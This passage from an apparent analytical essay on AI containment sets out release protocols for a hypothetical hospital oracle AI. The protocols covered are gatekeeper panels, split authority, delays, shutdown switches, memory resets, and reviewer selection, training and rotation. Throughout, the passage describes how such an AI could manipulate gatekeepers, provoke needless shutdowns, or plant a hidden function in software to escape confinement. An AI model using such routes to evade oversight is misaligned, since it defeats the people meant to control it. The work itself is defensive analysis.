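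If the second gatekeeper's existence is kept secret, the AI cannot tailor its argument to her or ask the first gatekeeper to pressure her. The first gatekeeper also can't leave the hard work to a colleague he has never heard of. But secrecy doesn't protect against an argument that would work on almost anyone. One participant in these discussions expected a superintelligent AI's best techniques to depend hardly at all on who was reading. If that is right, hiding the reader's identity achieves very little.

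Secrets of this kind are also hard to keep from insiders. Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A gatekeeper the AI had already persuaded could look for hidden colleagues in a similar way.

Another proposal gives each gatekeeper a separate copy of the AI, with no shared memory, and has other people review all the transcripts. If one copy tells the chemist that the link will save ten patients a month and another tells the security officer that it will save a hundred, the reviewers should notice. The usual objection is that identical copies can predict each other and settle on the same lie. An elaborate lie would be risky because no copy knows what the others were asked, but a simple one, such as "compound 7 is the best candidate", needs no coordination.

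The same discussions produced a more ambitious scheme in which transcript readers would have several jobs. Some look for lies and inconsistencies, and the operators destroy the AI if the readers find any. Others each follow a single line of argument. They can talk to the gatekeeper during scheduled breaks and hold up the release until they are satisfied that the gatekeeper has properly considered their point. A third group watches the gatekeeper for irrational behaviour and can declare the gatekeeper incompetent and in need of replacement.

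There is a good case for giving somebody that last job. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague with their behaviour, and their organisations had ignored the signs, though such signs are easier to recognise afterwards. But the power to replace gatekeepers also gives the AI a new way around the panel. If it persuades the reader who holds this power, she can declare the last person holding out to be irrational and bring in someone more agreeable. A reader should therefore be able to cancel a gatekeeper's approval, but a refusal should still count after the person who gave it has left.

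The drawback of isolating gatekeepers is that they can't combine what they know. The chemist may notice that the oracle's estimate is odd without seeing why it matters. The security officer would see why at once but can't tell that the number is odd without the chemist's help, so a panel that never met would miss the problem.

A panel can have some of both if members first vote in secret, without consulting each other, and meet only if they all vote for release. They may withdraw their approval at the meeting, but a member who refused gets no chance to reconsider. Discussion can then only prevent a release, so a member whom the AI has won over cannot use it to persuade one who refused. The hospital would lose some good requests because a gatekeeper misunderstood them. It could allow a new request after a month, although that would also give the AI another attempt.

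### Nuclear weapons, banks and hospital wards

The best-known rule requiring several people is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which the Department of Defense calls the most important aspect of procedural security. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two cleared people who understand the task must be present, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people instead of two (Bunn, 2004, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*).

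The detailed rules for two-person teams are more useful to a designer of gatekeeper protocols than the basic requirement that two people be present. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it is a violation for a lone person in a restricted zone to have an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. Two people who both have only interim clearance may not form a team. The people who control entry to the zone may not team up with anyone inside it. Each member of a team must take immediate steps to stop a wrong act, not just report it later.

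These rules are meant to keep two people from sharing a weakness, and a laboratory could copy most of them. For instance, it could forbid two newly trained gatekeepers from serving together, or treat any private conversation with the AI as a breach even if it caused no harm.

The two-person rule depends mainly on each person understanding the task well enough to see when the other is doing something wrong, which is much harder to reproduce with an AI's gatekeepers. If the AI is far better than either of them at deception, two gatekeepers may both mistake its manipulation for good advice. The rule was also made to stop one human from misusing a passive object, such as a nuclear weapon. It offers much less protection against an AI that is trying to recruit both people.

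Two people can fail together even against ordinary criminals. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to cooperate to open the vault, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to assassinate her. One was a longtime guard and personal favourite, and the other was new.

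Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% were conspiracies. That figure is not an estimate of c, because the database leaves out crimes that a second person prevented. It still suggests that independence is a poor default assumption. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat.

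Sagan's broader claim, that more guards can mean less security, is plausible but depends heavily on how strong the harmful effects are. Bunn tested this on Sagan's own model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. By my calculation, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn then changed one assumption, so that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting from it. The force now reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the multiplier is 0.95, it rises to almost 100% and stays there. Bunn found no public data to show which version is right, and he thought the real curve might differ between facilities and cultures.

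*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's mechanisms on a computer, with managers who keep hiring guards until the site seems secure enough. When each new guard might be an infiltrator and the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, security improves at first and then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lowers security further. Shirking adds to the damage. What Sagan calls overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected, does not make security fall by itself, but it leaves the site more exposed to an infiltrator.

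The simulation can only show what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but overcompensation seems a realistic danger for a laboratory with a panel. A hospital that would never let one tired doctor decide on the link may feel safe asking the oracle much riskier questions once five people have to sign.

Hospitals have their own version of the two-person rule, in which a second nurse checks a dangerous drug before the patient gets it. The check is less effective if the first nurse reads out the dose she has calculated and asks her colleague to confirm it, because the colleague is then likely to accept a mistake she would have caught by calculating the dose herself. A second gatekeeper who sees the first one's approval and reasons is in the same position, so she should not see them until she has reached her own decision.

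### How to test a panel

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a panel of gatekeepers against a persuasive AI. Yudkowsky never ran the committee versions of his game, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied one listener at a time. The case for panels therefore rests on arithmetic and on evidence from institutions that faced human opponents.

A useful experiment could be small and safe. Researchers could give volunteers a rule against approving a request, pay them to keep it, and let an AI try to talk them out of it. Some volunteers would decide alone and others in pairs whose members never meet. Let r1 be the share of single volunteers who refuse, and r2 the share of pairs in which both refuse. In the shared-weakness model, r1 = (1 − c)(1 − q) and r2 = (1 − c)(1 − q)^2, so c = 1 − r1^2/r2. If half of the single volunteers refused and both members refused in 31% of pairs,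 c would be about 0.2, and a bigger panel could not get the failure rate much below 20%. If both refused in only 25% of pairs, c would be zero. A third group could meet and talk before deciding, which would show whether discussion helps or hurts.

Bunn similarly wanted researchers to study how the size of a guard force affects its performance, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with weapons like those used in laser tag. He warned that guards know when they are being tested, which hides some of the shirking. Gatekeepers could face tests without warning during ordinary work, with a release button that secretly does nothing. The AI in the test would also have to know that it needed every gatekeeper's approval, or it would have no reason to search for an argument that works on all of them.

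## Gatekeepers who cannot release the AI

An alternative to a larger panel is to let some people talk to the AI but give the authority to release it only to others, who never read its messages. At the hospital, a chemist would question the oracle about antibiotics, and a safety director in another building would decide whether it gets the link to patient records.

An online post, *on the boxing of ais*, describes a simple version in which an "Observer" talks to the AI and then gives a report with little detail to a "Gatekeeper", who controls release. The Observer doesn't know who the Gatekeeper is, so she can't argue the AI's case to him in person.

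Police forces already give the jobs of talking and deciding to different people. Cambria, DeFilippo and colleagues (2002), in *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, discuss their work as hostage negotiators in New York and at the FBI. A negotiator answers to a commander at the scene, so they can refuse a demand without quarrelling with the person making it by saying, for instance, "My people won't let us do that". The chemist could truthfully tell the oracle the same thing.

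### A plea passed on by a colleague

If the oracle persuaded the chemist that the link would save lives, the AI would be out in Yudkowsky's game. Under this protocol, she still has to make the case to the director in her own words, because the rules forbid her to quote the oracle or forward its messages.

Much of what made AI persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't reach the director. He hears the two or three points that the chemist remembers, without the many factual claims or the instant answer to each objection. The oracle can't adapt to his reactions unless she reports them. It could ask her what he worries about and rehearse the conversation with her, so the rules should also forbid her to discuss him with the oracle.

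In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests resetting the oracle after each run to prevent some long-term plans. A reset would also make the oracle forget which arguments the chemist had already tried on the director, though she could remind it. *on the boxing of ais* suggests, in an aside, drugging the Observer to impair her memory instead. That seems worse, because a chemist who forgets each session can't notice when the oracle contradicts what it told her earlier.

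A sincere colleague with a good argument can still persuade the director. The chemist believes what she says, so he won't catch her lying, and he may have trusted her judgement about drugs for years. A short argument, such as "we lose ten patients a month because we lack this data", is easy to retell whether or not it is true.

People can also reproduce some of an AI's persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the AI to coach debaters, the debaters closed about a third of the gap in persuasiveness between themselves and the AI. The chemist is not a debater, but her afternoon with the oracle was a kind of coaching. She may also have an advantage over the debaters, who were arguing with strangers who had no reason to trust them.

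Let p be the chance that the AI persuades a reader to plead for it, and s the chance that the director agrees with a persuaded reader. With one reader, the AI gets out with probability ps. If n readers can each bring a plea, and the pleas succeed or fail independently, the probability is 1 − (1 − ps)^n. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for p and, except in the last row, 0.2 for s.

| Arrangement | Chance of release |
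|---|---|
| One reader, who can release the AI herself | 50% |
| One reader, who must persuade the director | 10% |
| Five readers, each of whom may plead with the director | 41% |
| One reader, and a director who always follows her advice | 50% |

The division helps a great deal with one reader and much less with five. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a proposal for testing dangerous AI systems, warns that every additional person who looks at the AI's output is another point of failure, even a well-informed and well-meaning researcher. The 41% figure is too high if the director is stubborn, since he would turn down all five readers for the same reason, and too low if he treats five similar pleas as independent confirmations.

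The last row describes a real danger, because a decider who never meets the AI depends on the people who do. In the discussion among Cambria and colleagues, Hugh McGowan, a retired New York police commander, recalls chiefs who demanded to know when a siege would end. He began telling them that the FBI average was ten to twelve hours. Most sieges ended in two or three, and one chief congratulated him on beating the FBI by five hours. McGowan's lie kept his superiors calm and probably did no harm, but a chemist persuaded by the AI might alter a figure with equally good intentions.

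### Forms, delays and off switches

The hospital could replace the chemist's speech with a form that has four yes-or-no questions and a score from 0 to 100. There are only 1,616 ways to fill it in (2^4 × 101), which leaves the chemist little room to persuade anyone. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends starting with automated tests that report only a percentage, because they give the AI far less opportunity to manipulate people than reading all its outputs would. *on the boxing of ais* also proposes replacing the Observer with a program, but says this would probably work better for testing an AI's decision-making than its morality.

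If a person fills in the form and the director has no other information, the director can only follow it or ignore it. One commenter on the post objected that whoever passes information to the gatekeeper is effectively a gatekeeper too, which is true whenever the director has no other source. The form should therefore ask for facts that someone else can check, such as how many patients died last month of infections that current drugs failed to cure, and the director should also get that number from the records office.

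A compulsory delay gives the director time to do so. The chemist files her request, the operators pause the oracle, and the director decides thirty days later. Nobody can shorten the wait. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* lists delays among the promising protections against social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and points out that people judge better when they have time to think.

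The earlier example of gatekeepers rated from 0 to 100 gives a rough idea of the benefit. About 10 in 100 would approve release right after the conversation, compared with about 3 in 100 if the AI's effect had faded as much as it did over months in the policy experiments. More of the effect might remain after only thirty days, and the effect of an argument that still seems sound on reflection might not fade at all.

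A delay also limits how often the AI can try. If each request has an independent 3% chance of success, an AI that gets one request a month has a 31% chance of getting out within a year. With one request a day for 250 days, it would almost certainly succeed.

Police negotiators believe delay helps because it gives someone time to sober up or calm down. One of them describes a siege that lasted 50 hours. An AI has no adrenaline to wear off, and if the operators leave it running, it can spend the month preparing its next plea. The benefit of the delay therefore has to come from its effect on the people overseeing the AI.

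Emergencies are the hardest case for this rule. The oracle may predict that an epidemic will reach the hospital within a week and ask for the link now. An exception for emergencies would give the oracle a reason to present every request as one. Without an exception, patients the link could have saved will sometimes die while the hospital waits. A hospital that isn't prepared to accept these deaths should not rely on the delay.

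Readers can also have the power to shut the AI down, provided they have no other power. If the oracle talks the chemist into using it, the hospital loses only some work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a theoretical case in which an AI might want to be shut down. Martin and colleagues studied a mathematical model of an ideal agent in which death counts as a reward of zero. In this model, an agent whose rewards are otherwise always negative would prefer to die. Such an AI might beg the chemist to switch it off.

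Most AIs with long-term goals would rather persuade the reader not to shut them down. It is therefore safe if an AI talks her into a shutdown, but her power to shut it down protects nobody if the AI can talk her out of using it. The hospital could partly correct for this by making shutdown the default, so that the oracle turns off after an hour unless someone who hasn't seen the conversation extends the session.

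Repeated shutdowns can also weaken oversight. Babcock and colleagues discuss tripwires, systems that automatically shut an AI down when they detect something suspicious, and warn that developers may ignore or disable any that seem to raise false alarms. Similarly, a patient AI could provoke the chemist into three needless shutdowns so that her managers take away her switch.

Restarting the AI needs as much protection as releasing it, since a shutdown achieves little if the chemist can change their mind and reverse it. Someone who doesn't read the AI's messages should decide whether to restart it, and the explanation they are given should not repeat what the AI wrote. Babcock and colleagues similarly suggest that alarm systems might need to censor the details of what triggered them.

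### What changes from the AI-box game

These rules remove the isolation and time pressure of Yudkowsky's game. The chemist can end the conversation whenever she likes, and she cannot release the oracle even if it persuades her completely. The director, who has not heard the conversation, decides weeks later whether to release it and may need others to agree.

*on the boxing of ais* concludes that the games show that humans are weak, not that boxing is hard, and that designers should stop making humans central to security. The first point is fair, but the second is difficult to put into practice because the director is also human and has to be willing to refuse a colleague he trusts.

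A gatekeeper with an off switch might do far better than Yudkowsky's opponents. Someone in the online discussion of the games proposed a version that is harder for the AI player, in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player has time for one prepared sentence. The proposer still claimed a decent chance of winning as the AI, at least against a gatekeeper who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box but had never played this version.

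*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* has a more useful plan for testing such claims. One player, the researcher, has a list of scientific questions and earns points by opening channels to the "AI" and getting correct answers. A team of experts in persuasion plays the AI, and the researcher loses many points if the team gets out. The average score over many games shows how well a set of rules balances safety against usefulness. If the organisers added a director who hears only from the researcher, they could estimate s instead of inventing it.

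### Answers that need no release

Dividing the jobs does little to prevent answer failure, because the chemist still reads the oracle's answers and acts on them. If she recommends compound 7, the company builds the factory with the oracle's control software, even though nobody has released the oracle.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice. If Alice is to produce technology that no human could have invented, she will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her. This can happen even if she isn't gullible, because she is only using the AI as intended.

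Yudkowsky raises a similar worry in *Dreams of Friendliness*, comparing people who use such powers to people casting spells they couldn't have written. He asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about those consequences as its users do and would warn the users. Both questions still apply when the users have no authority to release the AI.

The page about Alice is too sweeping when it concludes that people lose the safety of confinement once they let the AI affect the world. The hospital can test compound 7 on animals and then on patients, and drop it if it fails. The argument is much stronger for the factory's software, because no one may be able to find the hidden function.

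The oracle's answers can also reach the director despite the division. If the chemist publishes its review of hospital record systems in a journal, the director may read it there without knowing what wrote it. Advice to replace some network equipment may reach him as an ordinary budget request. Babcock and colleagues warn that the actions that release an AI can look harmless or unrelated, especially to people who don't know why it matters what they plug in. The director would have to ask where every such proposal came from, not only those labelled as requests for access.

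### A system with no release procedure

In the most radical version, nobody has the authority to release the AI. The hospital has no form for requesting the link and no code that enables it, and its policy is to delete the oracle when the project ends. Engineers could design the oracle's software on the assumption that it will never be connected, so that connecting it would mean rewriting it and moving it to other hardware. Officials would then have no switch that the AI could persuade them to flip.

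This could suit an oracle that the hospital will only ever use to answer questions. It makes less sense for a trial meant to show whether an AI is safe enough for wider use, since the AI would stay confined even after a good result. The researchers could use what they learned to build a safer successor, but if the confined AI helped to design it, that AI might achieve its goals through its answers.

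Whoever built the system can also change it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data without decrypting it first. An AI encrypted this way produces encrypted predictions and actions, but however strong the encryption is, a human operator still has the secret key and decides when to decrypt them.

Removing the safety director's authority may just move the decision to people above him. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* predicts that overconfident managers will eventually force researchers to remove the safeguards. It predicts that a race between developers will make this worse, because cautious developers must choose between deploying too early and arriving too late. Babcock and colleagues think competition would rule out the most restrictive measures, since any team that used them would fall behind. *Keeping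 Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts strong economic incentives to give AI systems more decision-making power once they outperform people at basically all jobs.

Managers and ministers can feel this pressure without talking to the AI. If the oracle has given the hospital two years of excellent answers, its record is a better argument for the link than anything it could say to the chemist. A government that wanted those results in every hospital could order the engineers to build the missing connection. Nobody chose these people as gatekeepers, and the rules that protect the director from persuasion don't apply to them.

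Readers can also act outside the procedure. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, tested the company's LaMDA language model and came to believe it was "a sweet kid". According to *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, he made confidential information about it public, invited a lawyer to represent it, and told a member of the House Judiciary Committee that Google was acting unethically. Google fired him, and LaMDA stayed where it was. That is some evidence that a company can withstand one persuaded reader. But Lemoine did all this even though LaMDA most likely had no plan to persuade anyone.

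Babcock and colleagues also consider an employee who deliberately releases an AI for ideological reasons. If the hospital has no release procedure, a chemist convinced that the oracle must have the link can only give up or break the rules, perhaps by copying the oracle's software onto a laptop. A slow procedure that nearly always ends in refusal may be safer than none, because she can use it to make her case, and the hospital then learns that the oracle has persuaded her. With or without a procedure, the hospital should treat engineers who can modify the system as able to release it, and keep them from reading what the oracle writes.

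## Selecting, training and rotating reviewers

However the hospital divides release authority, somebody has to read what the oracle writes. The hospital can try to choose readers who are hard to manipulate, train them, and rotate them out before the AI learns much about them.

### Choosing people who are hard to manipulate

Much of the research on who gives in to manipulation concerns phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. According to *A review of organization-oriented phishing research*, people in leadership positions fall for phishing less often than others. They are often conscientious (careful and dutiful) and not very agreeable (trusting and cooperative). The ideal reviewer would then have the same traits.

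A hospital that hired for disagreeableness might end up with a reader who resists the AI's charm but is willing to help it against the hospital. *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat* reports how willing people said they would be to commit fraud, sabotage or espionage against their own organisation in imagined situations. Less agreeable people were considerably more willing (the correlation between agreeableness and willingness was −0.50). More conscientious people were less willing (−0.37), so conscientiousness looks like the safer trait to choose.

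Thinking style is not very useful for selecting reviewers. Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion*, asked 651 people in Britain and the Gulf states to imagine that a developer in their online group wanted volunteers to try an app. Some versions of the request included a persuasion tactic and others did not. When people read that about 500 group members had installed the app, instead of about 5, their willingness to install it rose by roughly 2 points on a six-point scale. People differed in how strongly they responded, but their faith in intuition, enjoyment of hard thinking and appetite for emotion were poor predictors of who would respond most. For tactics based on popularity, likeability and authority, the three traits together explained between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variation.

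Findings about intuition point in opposite directions. Abuelezz and colleagues found that people who trust their intuition were slightly more swayed by the app's popularity, while the phishing review reports that such people in financial firms were less likely to engage with phishing emails. A hospital could not sensibly base its hiring on either result.

Other surveys have found more predictors, and possibly stronger ones. In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing*, which draws on five national surveys, willingness to share personal data predicted susceptibility, and so did scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. *When awareness is not enough* surveyed Chinese university students. Those who relied on mental shortcuts reported taking fewer precautions against scams (−0.49), and those who felt able to resist fraud reported taking more (0.69).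 But Yudkowsky's opponents had also felt able to resist, and the students were describing their own behaviour, so an overconfident student would give the same answers as a careful one.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports the evidence closest to a gatekeeper's job. The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that mixed manipulation, such as flattery and plugs for particular brands, into ordinary help. People who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's steering more often (0.22), but scores on a test of susceptibility to misinformation made no detectable difference. The researchers measured trust after the conversations, which might have changed it.

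Suppose trust in AI does predict giving in, and a correlation of 0.22 also applies to the earlier example, in which about 10 gatekeepers in 100 would approve release after talking to the AI. If the hospital hired only from the less trusting half of its candidates, about 7 in 100 would approve it. Screening is worth doing because a questionnaire costs almost nothing, but the hospital should not rely on it.

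The hospital could instead test behaviour, by letting an AI try to talk candidates into a harmless breach of the rules. Phishing tests suggest that the hospital would learn little from one such trial. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. About 10% of staff failed a typical test, but more than 56% clicked on a bad link at least once during the study. That is close to the 57% expected if everybody had an independent 10% chance of failing each of eight monthly tests (1 − 0.9^8). If the same people had failed every time, the total would have stayed near 10%.

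Real employees vary more than that. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study of people who had failed at least five tests in two years, and who kept failing more often than their colleagues even after intensive training. Repeated tests can therefore identify some people who should not be reviewers. Most of the others will still fail sometimes, and how often depends heavily on the message. At UC San Diego Health, 1% or 2% of recipients fell for the least effective emails and about 30% fell for the most effective.

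### Preparing reviewers

Most work on preparing people for manipulation builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He thought exposing people to weak versions of an argument could help them resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures as well as learn facts about them. A reviewer at the hospital might practise on a transcript in which an oracle supports its plea for the link with a dubious estimate of deaths, then go through it with a trainer who explains the trick.

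A plain warning can make an AI much less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their minds about a political question. Some first read a short notice saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Also telling some of them which side the AI would argue for made no further detectable difference.

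If a warning also halved the 14-point shift in the gatekeeper example, about 5 gatekeepers in 100 would approve release instead of 10. But the hospital may already have had most of this benefit, because anyone hired to guard an AI knows that it may try to manipulate them. Orchinik and Rand compared people who had read a warning with people who had not. A confined AI could also guess that someone has warned its readers, and begin by agreeing that they are right to be suspicious.

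Poonsiriwong and colleagues got a weaker result when they briefed people in advance on five kinds of manipulation. Participants followed the chatbot's steering 72% of the time without a briefing and about 60% of the time with one. With only 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Adding a drafting exercise to the briefing didn't help noticeably.

More worryingly, the briefed participants flagged only about one manipulative message in ten, even though they had just learned what to look for and could flag a message by clicking on it. Noticing manipulation also did not guarantee resisting it. Across the whole experiment, participants were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings or experiences, but they still followed its steering 73% of the time when it used that tactic.

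Training must also leave reviewers willing to accept honest answers, since a chemist who rejects everything the oracle writes is no use to the hospital. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell credible content from manipulative content. This is encouraging, but an oracle could still manipulate its readers with a selection of true statements, each of which a well-trained reviewer would correctly judge credible.

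### How long training lasts

The effect of inoculation fades within weeks. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for about a month after different kinds of preparation. One group read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. Another played *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn how misinformation works by spreading it themselves. The table gives the difference between prepared and unprepared people in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

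| Preparation | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, read once | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Text, read again after 8 days | – | – | 0.48 |
| Game, played once | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant |

The effect of reading the text once fell by about half in just over a week. A second reading seems to have helped, although the difference between one reading and two was not quite statistically significant. Maertens and colleagues found that the effect lasted longest in people who remembered the material best. On these figures, annual training for the hospital's reviewers would be close to useless for most of the year, and a short refresher every week or two would make more sense.

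Security training in workplaces has an even poorer record, especially when researchers measure what people do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found a large improvement in predictors of behaviour such as knowledge and attitudes (1.02 standard deviations). The estimated improvement in behaviour itself was 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so they could not rule out that training makes no difference to behaviour.

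At UC San Diego Health, employees who clicked on a test email saw either a training page or, in the control group, an error message. Ho and colleagues found that training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. They also found no relationship between how recently people had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to click. In earlier studies that they review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one study after one month.

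*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) appears to contradict this. At an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, susceptibility fell by 52% over six to eight months of regular tests with immediate feedback. But every employee took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Training also can't explain why susceptibility dropped to 3.1% during the summer holidays, when many employees ignored their email or opened it only on their return.

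Reviewers might do better than the employees at UC San Diego Health, where over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. A hospital could easily make a team of ten reviewers finish a course. Users who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but people who finish such courses may be more careful to begin with.

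Followers of the AI-box games have proposed stranger preparations for gatekeepers, including therapy, meditation, soldiers' techniques for resisting torture, and playing a few games as the AI. Meditation has a little support from a 2017 trial, described in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible to phishing than more training in rules or no training did. Playing the AI is probably the most useful of the other suggestions, because a gatekeeper who has tried to talk someone into a release is less likely to think that only fools give in.

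### Keeping contact short

A chemist who questions the same oracle every day for two years may come to like it. She will probably also depend on it, since its advice has made her career. By then the oracle will have learned which arguments she accepts and when she is tired. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tested personalised manipulation by giving an AI its listeners' answers to questionnaires. Two years of conversation would give the oracle far more information about the chemist.

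In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed forbidding long, undirected conversations with an oracle. Under such a rule, the chemist would submit a question about the twelve antibiotics, read the answer, perhaps ask for one clarification, and stop. She could not go on to discuss her work, her doubts about the hospital's management or whether the oracle is lonely.

The rule would have prevented some of the known releases in the AI-box games. Datawitch gave in only after about four hours, and Yudkowsky's games had a two-hour minimum. But short conversations can also have a large effect. The typical persuasive conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took 14 minutes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Much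 of that advice may have been good, so the trial doesn't show that people are easy to manipulate. But it suggests that an oracle wouldn't need to talk to the chemist for long to get them to test compound 7.

Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether persuasion grows with each further conversation, but the fading they measured, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months, gives some idea of how long a reviewer should rest. If the effect took seven and a half months to fade that far, losing the same proportion each month, and every session added the same amount, a reviewer with one session a month would eventually carry more than four times the effect of a single session. With one session every six months, the effect would level off at about 1.3 times. The true pattern is probably less regular, but a break of a few weeks is still a short rest.

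### Resetting the AI

Limits on contact restrict what the reader brings from one session to the next. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested restricting the AI in the same way, by having the operators reset the oracle to its original state after each answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom included his idea in their 2012 paper. After a reset, the oracle has no record that the chemist has a sick father, or that she almost agreed to the link on Tuesday.

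A reset erases the AI's memory but not its goals. If the oracle has the same goal in every run, it can pursue a long plan without remembering any of it. In the factory example, the oracle only has to recommend compound 7 in the first run. A month later, an engineer asks how to design the factory, and the oracle recommends a design that only an AI could program. When somebody asks it for the software, it adds the hidden function. Each time, the oracle infers from the question how far the plan has got and works out the next step.

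The hospital's staff will also restore much of the lost memory. To avoid explaining twelve antibiotics from scratch every morning, the chemist will paste yesterday's answer into today's question, and the oracle can write its answers with that in mind. The hospital could forbid this, though the work would then take longer. A reset would work much better on an AI that cared only about its current answer, but it can't remove an AI's long-term goals.

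### The weakest reviewer

Rotation reduces each reviewer's contact with the AI but exposes more people to it. Suppose that 2% of otherwise suitable reviewers would give in after one short exchange. A single reviewer has only a 2% chance of being one of them, but if the hospital uses 50 reviewers over the year, the chance that at least one would give in is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

The hospital has to weigh this against the danger of slow influence. Suppose it divides 250 sessions a year equally among m reviewers, and that doubling a reviewer's sessions roughly quadruples the danger of slow influence for that person. If a single reviewer handling all 250 sessions would have an 86% chance of giving in gradually, the chance that at least one of the m reviewers gives in gradually is 1 − e^(−2/m), and the chance that nobody gives in for either reason is 0.98^m × e^(−2/m).

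| Reviewers sharing 250 sessions | Someone gives in at once | Someone gives in gradually | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 86% | 87% |
| 5 | 10% | 33% | 39% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 64% | 4% | 65% |

With these invented numbers, ten reviewers are best, and fifty are much worse than five. If better selection reduced the share of highly susceptible people at the hospital from 2% to 1%, the best team would have about fourteen members and the overall risk would be about 25%.

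Rotation helps in this example only because each further session with the same person is assumed to be more dangerous than the last. If every session carried the same risk, the AI would have the same chance of success over 250 sessions whether it spoke to one person or fifty. The phishing results make this a serious possibility, because they suggest that many failures depend on the message and the day. If every reviewer had a 2% chance of giving in at each session, the chance of at least one failure in 250 sessions would be 99%, however the hospital shared them out.

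The 2% figure is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2 in 100 suitable people would give in, the hospital would have to test about 150 of them and see every one refuse. Those tests would need an AI as persuasive as the oracle.

A single susceptible reviewer matters most when that person can do serious harm alone. If any one reader could approve the link alone, the 64% would be the chance of a release. A rule requiring several signatures would mean the AI had to persuade more people. In the antibiotic case, the danger depends on whether the hospital starts work as soon as one chemist recommends compound 7.

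Other professions use rotation to guard against slow influence. To stop auditors from getting too close to the people they check, American law makes the partner in charge of a public company's audit hand over after five years, and European law generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten. Limits this long would not protect against an AI that could manipulate a reviewer in an afternoon. Accountants also still argue about whether compulsory changes of firm improve audits, because a new auditor doesn't know the company and may miss what the old one would have noticed. A chemist new to reviewing an oracle's figures has the same problem.

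Banks provide a better reason to rotate reviewers. American regulators have long advised them to make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that somebody else does their work and may discover a fraud. A hospital could likewise give a reviewer leave and have the replacement judge some recent questions without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This might reveal a chemist who had started to pass on the oracle's pleas. It is less likely to reveal an answer failure. An embezzler often has to keep altering the books and can't do so while on leave, but once the factory is running the oracle's code, nobody has to do anything further to keep the failure hidden.

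## Answers screened by other AI systems

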